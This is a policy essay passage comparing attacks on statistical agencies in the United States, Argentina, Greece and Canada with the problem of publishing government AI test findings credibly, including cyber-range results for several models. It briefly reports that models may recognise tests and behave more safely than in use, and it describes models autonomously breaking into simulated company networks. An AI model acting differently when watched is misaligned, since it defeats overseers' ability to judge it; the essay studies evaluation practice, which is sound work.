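The report's large revisions could have caused some of that rise. Bloom and colleagues used the earlier reports to estimate how much the index usually moves after a revision of a given size. By their estimate, a revision of 258,000 jobs would move it only about 8 points, which left 118.4 points of the rise unexplained by the revisions.

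They next tried two ways of separating the effect of the firing from that of the week's other news. Adriana Kugler had announced her resignation from the Federal Reserve's board on the same afternoon as the firing. A Google News search found 400 articles naming McEntarfer and 168 naming Kugler, which would attribute 70% of the rise, or 83.4 points, to the firing. They treat this as an upper limit. Their preferred estimate is 22.0 points, or 18.6% of the rise, because 47 of the 253 articles they counted containing the word "uncertainty" also mentioned McEntarfer or the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

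They then converted the rise into dollars using an earlier study by Baker, Bloom and Davis, in which a 90-point rise lasting a month went with a 1.1% fall in industrial production. A 22-point rise would therefore cut output by 0.27%, or $83.6 billion in an economy of $31.1 trillion. Because the index had risen for only one week, they multiplied by 12/52 and got $19.3 billion. They rounded this to $20 billion, compared it with the bureau's $704 million budget, and reported a loss of about $25 for every dollar of budget.

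The table repeats the last steps for each way of counting. The last row is an illustration, and the last column shows each loss divided by $704 million without rounding.

| Share of the rise credited to the firing | Points on the index | Lost output | Loss per dollar of BLS budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, after allowing for the revisions | 118.4 | $103.9 billion | $148 |
| Articles naming McEntarfer, against those naming Kugler | 83.4 | $73.2 billion | $104 |
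| "Uncertainty" articles that mention McEntarfer or BLS | 22.0 | $19.3 billion | $27 |
| The same, if half of those articles were only about the jobs report | 11.0 | $9.7 billion | $14 |

That day's tariff news is a serious problem for the upper rows. On the evening of 31 July, Trump signed an order imposing tariffs on 66 countries, the European Union and Taiwan, to begin on 7 August, according to an Associated Press report in the Dayton Daily News. Bloom and colleagues chose a short window partly to avoid the tariff news of early and mid July, but their "after" week starts the morning after this order and ends on the day it took effect. Comparing McEntarfer's coverage with Kugler's leaves out the tariffs.

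Share prices fell that day too, with the S&P 500 down more than 1%. Reuters attributed the fall to the three causes named in its headline, *Wall St selloff sparked by Trump tariffs, Amazon results, weak payrolls* (2025). Employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, fewer than the roughly 100,000 economists expected (GBH, 2025). The firing became public only about an hour and a half before the market closed, so it cannot explain much of the fall.

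The preferred count handles the tariffs better because it attributes less than a fifth of the rise to the firing. But nearly any article about a weak jobs report mentions the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and many would have used the word "uncertainty" even if McEntarfer had kept her job. If that were true of half of the 47 articles, the loss would fall to about $14 per dollar. The loss could also be larger, because the calculation assumes that the uncertainty lasted one week. Bloom and colleagues argue that doubts about the data outlast the headlines, and assuming a full month would multiply the result by more than four.

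The estimate is probably too high because it applies a fall in industrial production to the whole economy, and factory output varies more than service output. The index also counts newspaper articles rather than measuring trust, which hardly changed in the polls taken that August.

The estimate is rough evidence that attacking a statistical agency can cost a country several times the agency's budget. The paper compares the damage from one event with the cost of running BLS for a year, so the estimate does not mean that another dollar for BLS would produce $25 of benefit.

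### Argentina's false inflation rate

In Argentina the government changed the official inflation figures. The statistics institute, INDEC, belonged to the economy ministry. The law kept the names of the shops that supplied prices confidential, but it did not protect the statisticians' jobs. Early in 2007 the commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, demanded the names of the shops. Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index, resisted, and the government replaced her. Over the next few years official inflation stayed between about 7% and 11%, while private economists put it at 20% or more.

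Many people had reason to notice that Argentina's official inflation figure was too low. Shoppers could see the prices, and unionised staff at INDEC, the national statistics agency, protested in public. Argentina had also issued bonds whose payments rose with official inflation, so a low figure saved the government money at investors' expense, which gave investors good reason to pay for a better measurement.

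Independent evidence on Argentina's inflation came from provinces that kept publishing their own price indices, including San Luis, where a rival branch of the President's Peronist movement governed. The economist Alberto Cavallo also collected prices from supermarket websites every day between October 2007 and March 2011. His method gave results close to official inflation in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but in Argentina it gave about 20% a year against an official rate of about 8%. The Argentine result was hard to dismiss, because a faulty method should have given wrong results in the other countries too.

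In 2011 the government fined private economists, including Bevacqua, who published higher estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, began announcing an average of the private estimates every month. In February 2013 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina for its inflation and growth data, the first time it had censured any country.

None of this made the government publish an honest index promptly. It replaced the discredited index in 2014, but people soon doubted the new figures too. Real change came after Mauricio Macri won the presidency in 2015. His government put Jorge Todesca, one of the economists whose firms had been fined, in charge of INDEC, stopped publishing the index for several months and began a new one in June 2016. Bevacqua came back but left within weeks, after a dispute over how soon a reliable index could be ready. The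 IMF lifted its censure in November 2016, nearly ten years after the manipulation began.

Strain warned in his op-ed that Argentina's interest rates rose and its debt crisis worsened once markets stopped believing the data. The false figures probably contributed, but they were not the only cause, since the 2014 default followed an American court ruling in favour of creditors who had refused earlier settlements.

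### Greece prosecutes its chief statistician

In Greece, by contrast, politicians attacked a figure that was right. For years Greece had reported deficits that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, would not fully accept. In 2009 the official forecast of that year's deficit jumped from 3.7% of GDP to 12.5% after a change of government. Parliament then created an independent statistical authority, ELSTAT, and Andreas Georgiou, who had spent two decades at the IMF, took charge in August 2010. That November ELSTAT put the 2009 deficit at 15.4%, partly because it now counted the losses of state-owned companies that earlier figures had left out. Eurostat published the number without reservations and continued to accept Greek figures.

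A member of ELSTAT's own board accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to justify harsh terms for Greece's rescue loans. Politicians on both the right and the left repeated the accusation, although Greece had agreed its first rescue in May 2010, three months before he arrived. In 2013 prosecutors charged him with a felony punishable by up to life in prison. Greek courts repeatedly dropped and reopened the case before clearing him in 2019.

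In 2017 a court convicted him of a lesser offence, sending the figures to Eurostat without his board's approval, and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. Yet the European code of practice for statistics makes the head of a statistical office solely responsible for such decisions, so a board vote would have undermined the independence that the new law was supposed to create. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had denied him a fair trial, because its highest court had not explained why it refused to refer the matter to the EU's Court of Justice.

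Legal independence protected the deficit figure but not Georgiou, who published it. Foreign governments and lenders could rely on Eurostat's judgment of the figure. In Greece, that judgment carried less weight with people who thought European institutions had imposed the cuts. Georgiou left office in 2015, and his case may well have made capable statisticians hesitate to apply for the job.

### Canada's census and the law that followed

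The Canadian dispute was over a method, not a published number. In June 2010 the Conservative government replaced the compulsory long census form, which one household in five received, with a voluntary survey, arguing that the state should not threaten people with penalties for refusing to answer personal questions. That is a reasonable political judgement, and the law left it to the cabinet. The chief statistician, Munir Sheikh, had no fixed term and no legal authority over the decision.

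The minister in charge, Tony Clement, gave the public the impression that Statistics Canada thought the voluntary survey would work as well as the compulsory census. Sheikh resigned on 21 July and wrote in a short statement that a voluntary survey "can not" replace a compulsory census. Hundreds of organisations, including business groups, cities and religious bodies, also objected, but the government went ahead with the voluntary survey.

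The results supported Sheikh's view. About 69% of households answered the voluntary survey in 2011, compared with about 94% for the compulsory form in 2006. Statistics Canada sent the voluntary survey to one household in three to make up for refusals, but it still withheld results for about a quarter of the country's local areas because too few people had replied. A Liberal government restored the compulsory form in November 2015, the day after it took office, and nearly 98% of households answered it in the next census.

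Parliament changed the law in December 2017 to give the chief statistician a five-year term, authority over methods and releases, and protection from removal by the cabinet except for cause. A government that wants to override the chief statistician on methods or releases must issue an order and put it before Parliament. The cabinet still approves the census questions, so a future government could start a similar dispute, but it could no longer falsely claim that the statisticians agreed with it.

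According to The Census Project's *Statistical Agency Integrity and Independence Act* (2026), a US bill from Democratic congressman George Whitesides would let the President remove the heads of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and two other agencies only for cause, such as proven neglect of duty.

The courts may not uphold such a rule. According to the employment law firm Littler, the Supreme Court has given the President broad authority, with some limits, to fire agency leaders. In 2020 it struck down the same kind of protection for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which, like BLS, has a single head. A defender of the bill could reply that a commissioner who only publishes figures has much less power than an official who can punish companies.

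Even when a rule against removing officials without cause is valid, people can still argue over what counts as cause. When Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor with this protection, the administration relied on allegations of mortgage fraud, as the Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and “For Cause” Removal Provisions* explains. A president could look for a similar allegation against a statistician.

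### What helped

| Episode | What the law left exposed | Best outside evidence | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | The commissioner's job | State tax records that match the monthly figures | A career economist took over after a year |
| Argentina, from 2007 | The office and its staff | Provincial and online price indices | New index in 2016, under a new government |
| Greece, from 2010 | The chief statistician, to prosecutors | Eurostat's acceptance of the figures | Cleared of the main charge in 2019 |
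| Canada, 2010 | The choice of method | The low response to the voluntary survey | Compulsory form back in 2015, new law in 2017 |

Rival measurements did the most to establish the truth, exposing a false figure in Argentina and supporting an honest one in the United States. They worked because the rivals did not need the government's permission. Anyone can record supermarket prices. Testing an unreleased AI model, however, requires the company's permission, and a government that has asked its own testers to keep quiet can also ask the company to refuse others. Open-weight models are much more like supermarket prices, because outsiders can test them without the company's permission.

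Public resignations help when they contradict a specific claim. Sheikh's statement settled within a day whether Statistics Canada agreed with its minister, while Chris Fall's unexplained resignation from CAISI gave outsiders no such information. But a resignation also removes the person most willing to object and lets the government choose the successor. Sheikh's resignation did not save the Canadian census form in 2010, though it gave the next government a strong argument for restoring it.

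The IMF's censure and Eurostat's approval helped foreign lenders judge which figures to trust, but they did not bring honest inflation figures to Argentina or spare Georgiou nine more years of trials. Foreign reviewers may persuade people at home only when those people have no grievance against them. A British review of an American AI finding might therefore persuade both parties more easily than an EU review, because Republicans trust the EU on AI much less than Democrats do.

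Elections did more than any reviewer to end the abuses in Argentina and Canada. Outside evidence served as an accurate record until someone in power wanted to use it.

### Weakening an agency without attacking it

A government can also damage a statistical agency by letting it shrink. By July 2026, all 13 main American statistical agencies had lost staff since January 2025, according to the American Statistical Association (2026). Six had lost at least a third of their workforce, two had lost more than two thirds, and only six had permanent heads. Headcount at BLS fell by 20% in one fiscal year (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

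The figures themselves were affected. In the spring of 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) stopped collecting consumer prices in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo and dropped about 350 of its producer price indices, as Axios' *Trump cuts threaten jobs, inflation data collection* (2025) reported. It later suspended about 15% of its price sample in 72 other areas. Then a 43-day government shutdown stopped the household survey, so BLS could not publish an unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap in its history.

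Cuts like these can make a figure less reliable without anyone falsifying it, and they are much harder to attribute to politics than a firing. BLS's budget had already fallen by 19% after inflation since 2009, under presidents of both parties, and an administration that cuts most agencies can truthfully say it did not single out the statisticians. According to Newsday, the researchers who tracked the cuts for the American Statistical Association had little detail to work with because the agencies would not supply it.

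Shierholz said in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* that whistleblowers would expose any meddling, and that lost trust and withheld resources might do more harm in the long run. Each can worsen the other. In The Indiana Lawyer's *Labor statistics agency aims to calm furor after Trump fires commissioner*, Katharine Abraham, who led BLS under Clinton and George W. Bush, worried less about a commissioner rigging the numbers than about employers and households no longer responding to a bureau they don't trust. Fewer responses mean larger revisions, which a politician can then cite as proof of fraud.

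The career staff are the remaining protection, and that may weaken too. The administration plans to reclassify about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy so that it can fire them more easily. Groshen told Reuters that statisticians produce figures that affect policy but do not make policy themselves, and she feared the administration would not recognise the difference. If it extended the change to BLS, a future president could replace some of the roughly 40 people who finalise the jobs numbers, as well as the commissioner, who does not work on them.

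## Can findings about AI be released the way statistics are?

Statisticians wrote their release rules for figures produced every month by the same method. A jobs report comes out on a known date and looks much like the one before it, and within about a year BLS can check it against tax records. Findings about AI have few of these advantages, so an AI testing centre that tried to copy Directive No. 3 exactly would find some of its rules easy to follow and others impossible.

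### Why AI tests are harder to release than surveys

BLS can compare this month's payroll figure with decades of earlier ones, but AI tests become too easy within months. In April 2026, UK AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which no model had done before. By December, AISI had built a series of harder networks, and two models had beaten the hardest one.

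Public benchmarks also become less useful over time. The July assessment of Kimi K3 relied on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. At the time, the strongest models managed the most serious kind of break-in on only about half of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. On a version rebuilt from software flaws of the previous three months, it scored 39%. The older flaws may have been in its training data, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, July's scores and the new scores can't form a single series.

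The system under test also changes. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in training) of Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for an earlier checkpoint with the same name.

A model may fail a test because the testers did not try hard enough. AISI gives each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks and caps every attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The fixed cap keeps scores comparable, but it doesn't show whether a model would succeed with more tokens. On AISI's hardest network, GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens per run, about 29 times as many, though short tasks need fewer.

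Tests of how a model behaves have another weakness. Apollo Research (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for deception, warns that a model may recognise a test and behave more safely in it than it would in use. Survey respondents also change their answers for interviewers, but statisticians can often check those answers against records.

Assessments of AI also depend on access that a few companies control. If one of the 121,000 employers in the payroll survey refuses to answer, the figure loses little accuracy. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, so one refusal leaves out a large share of them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often give outside evaluators limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Tech Policy Press argues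 that CAISSI's testing may be rigorous but is not independent of the industry, because it depends on agreements with the companies.

Nobody can misuse the unemployment rate, whereas the details of a successful AI attack could help a criminal repeat it.

Forecasts of catastrophe are the hardest to handle because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to score them against. If one official body put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another put it at 0.1%, ten years without a catastrophe would do little to show which was right. The probability of ten such years is about 90% under the first estimate and 99% under the second, so someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right would still give the first a 48% chance.

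### The Zero Energy test

UK AISI's report of 1 December 2026 on its Zero Energy test is a good case for trying out the statistical rules because the institute disclosed so much. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, and it imitates the systems of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its security design.

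AISI told each model to take control of the company's research systems and gave no further instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time. The widely reported time of 5 hours 18 minutes was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

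Zorz lists several smaller limitations that AISI disclosed, besides the missing safeguards and the lack of a security team. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which is unusual for a company today. Because of the set-up error, the models began roughly where an attacker would be after first getting into the network, although they had no passwords.

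A Republican who suspects testers of looking for reasons to regulate could ask whether the models would have got in at all without that head start. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, could support that doubt, since it reports that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Irregular also found GPT-6 Astra hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection (52% against 51%), the part of an attack that Zero Energy left out. The two results may be compatible, if a network with one protection off and a foothold supplied does not count as fully hardened, or if AISI let the model run for longer. Each tester would have to run the model on the other's network to find out.

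A Democrat who suspects officials of being lenient with a favoured industry would ask different questions. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the model's launch. OpenAI published the model's safety documentation on 17 November, and the public got the government's result two weeks later. Who chose that date, and had OpenAI seen the report by then? AISI tested only OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' later. It also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which may be how most criminals would use them.

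Both readers would want to know how well the safeguards work. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined attacker can try more than once, although OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. AISI's result covers only the model without these protections.

### Statistical practices and their AI versions

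The table shows how assessors could adapt each statistical practice to AI findings. "Tried" means that an assessor has used the practice with an AI finding at least once, not that anyone has shown it raises trust.

| Statistical practice | Version for AI | Main obstacle | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar set a year ahead | Deadline that runs from a model's public release, and a public list of tests begun | Companies choose launch dates, and some flaws need time to fix | Untested |
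| Limited pre-release access | Published list of who sees a draft, with the company allowed only to correct facts | The company needs early warning of flaws | Untested as a published rule |
| Published method | Open method, with the questions secret until testers retire them | Models learn published questions | Secret questions tried, later release untested |
| Error margin | Number of runs and a range for the success rate | The range covers only luck | Tried |
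| Revision | Old result stays public beside the new one, with reasons | Changes go mostly upwards | Tried by a contractor |
| Finding kept apart from policy advice | One body reports the test, another advises | The result means little without some interpretation | Tried in Britain |
| Confidential data behind a public total | Public summary, and a full report for legislators of both parties or an inspector general | Leaks, and readers who may not explain their doubts | Untested |

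### A deadline in place of a calendar

If an AI testing centre published only on fixed dates, such as once a quarter, a company could launch a model the day after a report, and the next report would be three months away. A publication deadline counted from the launch date would avoid this. AISI took two weeks to publish its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, which shows that a short deadline is practical. Its tests ended before the launch, so it might be able to publish on launch day.

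Sometimes the testers will have found a flaw that the company has not yet fixed. They could then announce on the due date that they are withholding part of the finding, and say when they will reconsider. Outsiders would still learn on schedule that there was something to ask about.

A deadline does not help if nobody knows that a test took place. Medical researchers register trials before they begin so that they cannot quietly drop an unwelcome result, and an AI testing centre could keep a similar register. Each entry would list the model, the kind of test and the date testing began, and the centre would publish it when the model is released. Readers of CAISSI's publications could then tell whether it had tested American models without reporting it or had not tested them at all. A company that volunteers for testing might object that an entry without a result looks like a bad result. That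 is a real drawback, but the company could avoid it by agreeing to publication.

### Who sees the finding first

Statistical agencies let as few people as possible see results before publication. AI testers have to tell the company about a flaw early so that it can fix it, which also gives the company time to prepare its own account of the result. Testers cannot always withhold results from other officials either. Within about a day of AISI's report, the NCSC advised organisations to reassess their defences, so it almost certainly knew the result beforehand. This early notice probably helped defenders.

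Testers can publish a list of early readers and the hour each received the draft. They could also let the company correct facts but not wording, and print its objections beside the finding, as GAO does with the agencies it audits. Ministers who have no part in the response could wait for the public release, as the Chancellor now does for the inflation rate. The White House would probably resist such a rule for CAISI, since it has recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

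### Open methods and secret questions

AISI published a technical report alongside its article on Zero Energy. Most critics of AI developers get less than that from companies. An agency can also invite comments on a method before using it, much as BLS gives notice of changes to its surveys. NIST opened a draft guide to evaluating AI systems for public comment until 6 October 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). But the guide is meant to help organisations build tests for their own purposes, and such tests are harder to compare with one another. It does not commit the government to any method for the strongest models.

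Test questions are harder to make public than methods. CAISSI keeps PortBench private, so doubters have to take its questions on trust. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe how developers protect their models and evaluators protect their held-out questions.

NIST started the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes an isolated environment where researchers can have models tested on data the models have not seen. AITE belongs to a different part of NIST from CAISSI and does not test for dangers. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes itself as a "neutral 3rd party" between two groups of volunteers. Data providers supply a dataset that nobody else can see and a task to perform on it, and model providers submit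 a model. NIST runs the models on the data, scores them all the same way, and publishes a leaderboard that gives each score with a measure of its uncertainty.

Several features of AITE would suit tests of dangerous capabilities. The questions come from many suppliers rather than a single office, so slanting the whole set would require coordination. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, which stops officials from moving a disliked company to the front of the queue. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a legal category for sensitive material that is not secret, while still publishing the results.

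The programme is too young to show whether the public would believe it. It began with three tasks and results from one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first tasks as interpreting images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST warns against expecting a model to do as well on new data as it did in the tests. Taking part is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor score can stay away. NIST also chooses which data providers to accept in the early phases, partly by how easily their tests will fit into the programme.

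Politics can affect that kind of choice. In a March update, NIST (2026) listed the tasks the administration had set for it, which included testing Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points and removing references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guide to managing AI risk. A Democrat could conclude that the White House decides what counts as a risk. A Republican could reply that those references were themselves political and that an earlier administration had added them. Keeping test questions secret makes it easier for both to be suspicious.

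Testers could reduce the suspicion without revealing the questions. Before a test, they could publish a digital fingerprint of the question file, a short code that would change if anyone altered a question. Once models had made the test obsolete, the testers would release the file so that anyone could confirm it was the original and judge whether the questions had been fair. AI tests become obsolete so quickly that the wait might be only a year or so. In the meantime, each party could nominate experts to read the questions confidentially. NIST's road map includes neither the fingerprint nor the later release.

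### Error margins for a dozen runs

Suppose a model breaks into a simulated network in 9 runs out of 10. Its success rate in the test is 90%, but ten more runs might well go differently. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. For *s* successes in *n* runs, with *p* = *s*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, one standard method, the Wilson interval, gives

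(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 9 in 10, the formula gives (1.092 ± 0.267) / 1.384, or roughly 60% to 98%. The table shows the same calculation for results AISI has published.

| Model and test | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 32-step attack | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version, 32-step attack | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
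| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, 32-step attack | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The apparent doubling between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be due to chance. If both versions were equally capable, a difference at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time. A newspaper that reported the 3 and the 6 without the ranges would suggest a trend that the data cannot support.

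More runs would narrow the range, to between 83% and 94% if 90 of 100 succeeded. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 100 runs would take about $16,800 of computing, which governments can afford. UK AISI and CAISI have already put 95% intervals on their published chart of ExploitBench scores, and the experiments on official statistics suggest that giving a numerical range does little to reduce trust.

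However, the interval covers only random variation between runs on the same network. All 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes came on a single network, which is like surveying one employer 12 times. A margin of error for company networks in general would require dozens of different networks, and Zero Energy alone took five months to design, build and secure. Until those networks exist, evaluators can claim only that the model almost always beats this one, and they should list the ways it differs from a real network.

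### Revisions that mostly go up

Upward and downward revisions to the payroll figure nearly cancel out over the years. Revisions to AI capability findings will not, because testers with more time, money or skill can find that a model does better than its first test suggested but can hardly find that it does worse. According to Thesis9, AISI wrote that readers should take its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and that it had repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026. Readers who don't know why this happens could take repeated upward revisions as proof that the testers like to alarm people. The remedy is to explain the direction before the first revision, as AISI did.

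The set-up error is an exception, because correcting it could lower the result. In the next version, AISI plans to test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. If the models fail from outside, the institute will have to publish a lower figure than the one that made headlines, and readers can judge its candour partly by how prominently it does so.

A published revision should also make clear whether the model changed, the test changed or the testers worked harder. Running an older model on each new test helps, because it links the old results to the new. AISI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, although a model that fails every attempt gives only a weak link.

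The defence contractor Booz Allen provides an example from outside government of how to revise published findings. Its report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks AI models by their ability to attack networks. When Booz Allen tested newer models, it reprinted its first report unchanged and added a section that replaces the old rankings where the two differ, so readers can see both versions.

Dated forecasts could provide part of the track record that catastrophes cannot. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". He was frank that the forecast was wrong, but outsiders cannot score it without a date and a probability. If AISI stated before each new test how likely it thought a model was to pass within six months, it would have a track record after a dozen tests. The NCSC could do the same with its phrase "highly likely"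 and check whether about 80 to 90% of the events it described that way happened. Skill at predicting test results would not prove skill at predicting disasters, but the record would show whether the forecasters tend to exaggerate, which is what a suspicious reader most wants to know.

### Keeping the result apart from the advice

Britain separated findings from advice in December 2026. AISI reported what the models had done, and the NCSC told organisations what to do about it. A reader who thinks the NCSC is alarmist can therefore reject its advice and still accept that the models succeeded in every completed run. The separation was incomplete, because the NCSC had also reviewed the design of the network whose result it was commenting on.

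Wording is harder to keep neutral. American statistical agencies must describe their figures in policy-neutral terms, and a BLS commissioner who announced that employers had "blown through" a forecast would cause a small scandal. De Zoete posted that the models "blew through" the institute's tests, and a headline repeated the phrase. His surprise was newsworthy and probably sincere. But a tester who wants to convince people hostile to regulation would do better to describe the results neutrally, let others characterize them, and decide before the test whether the headline figure will be the best run or the median.

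A bare count also means little to the public without some interpretation. AISI interpreted its results as support for OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. One of OpenAI's criteria for the rating is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. Comparing a result with a published threshold is better than inventing a description afterward, but OpenAI set this threshold and can change it. A threshold that government had set before the tests, after consulting people from both parties, would be more convincing but much harder to agree on.

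### A public summary and a full report

Statistical agencies publish totals and keep individual answers confidential. An AI testing centre could similarly publish a summary and keep the full report confidential. The summary would give the model, the dates, the number of runs, the success rate with its margin of error, the limits of the test and the list of early readers. The full report would add whatever could help an attacker or spoil the test, such as records of the successful runs, unfixed flaws and the secret questions.

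In the United States, the full report could go on the same day to the chair and the senior minority member of the congressional committees that oversee NIST. Their staff, perhaps with technical help from GAO, would compare it with the public summary. The chair and the senior minority member would then each say publicly whether the summary leaves out or softens anything that would change a reader's view of the risk. If both said it did not, voters of either party would have the word of someone on their own side who had read the full report. Members of Congress are more likely to make the effort if they are always asked the same question and must answer within, say, ten days.

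The scheme would work poorly when the two members disagreed. A member who answered yes could not explain why without revealing the secret, so the public would hear an unexplained warning from one politician and reassurance from the other, and would probably split along party lines. Members might also start giving whichever answer suits their party. Companies could object too, because each extra reader makes a leak more likely, and a company that fears leaks can withdraw from voluntary testing.

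An inspector general could do the comparison instead and publish a longer opinion. The Labor Department's inspector general has done similar work on BLS's release procedures, establishing to the minute when a contractor moved the files. But presidents can dismiss inspectors general, and President Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025, so Democrats may discount a favourable opinion from one he appointed. Sending the full report to both the committees and the inspector general would let each make up for some of the other's weaknesses, but more people would read it.

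Congress has long used this arrangement for intelligence. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from several parties, also reads secret material and publishes redacted reports. There is no public sign that either country has done this with AI assessments. In August 2026 Representative Khanna, the senior Democrat on a committee concerned with Chinese AI, had to write a letter asking what had stopped and why, which suggests he was not getting CAISI's unpublished work.

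Giving insiders more access does not by itself inform the public, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The confidential tier therefore needs an expiry date. Officials could be required to publish the full report after six months unless they gave a reason for keeping each withheld part secret. Some of it would be harmless well before then, since Anthropic, for example, fixed the flaw behind the Fable 5 order in under three weeks.
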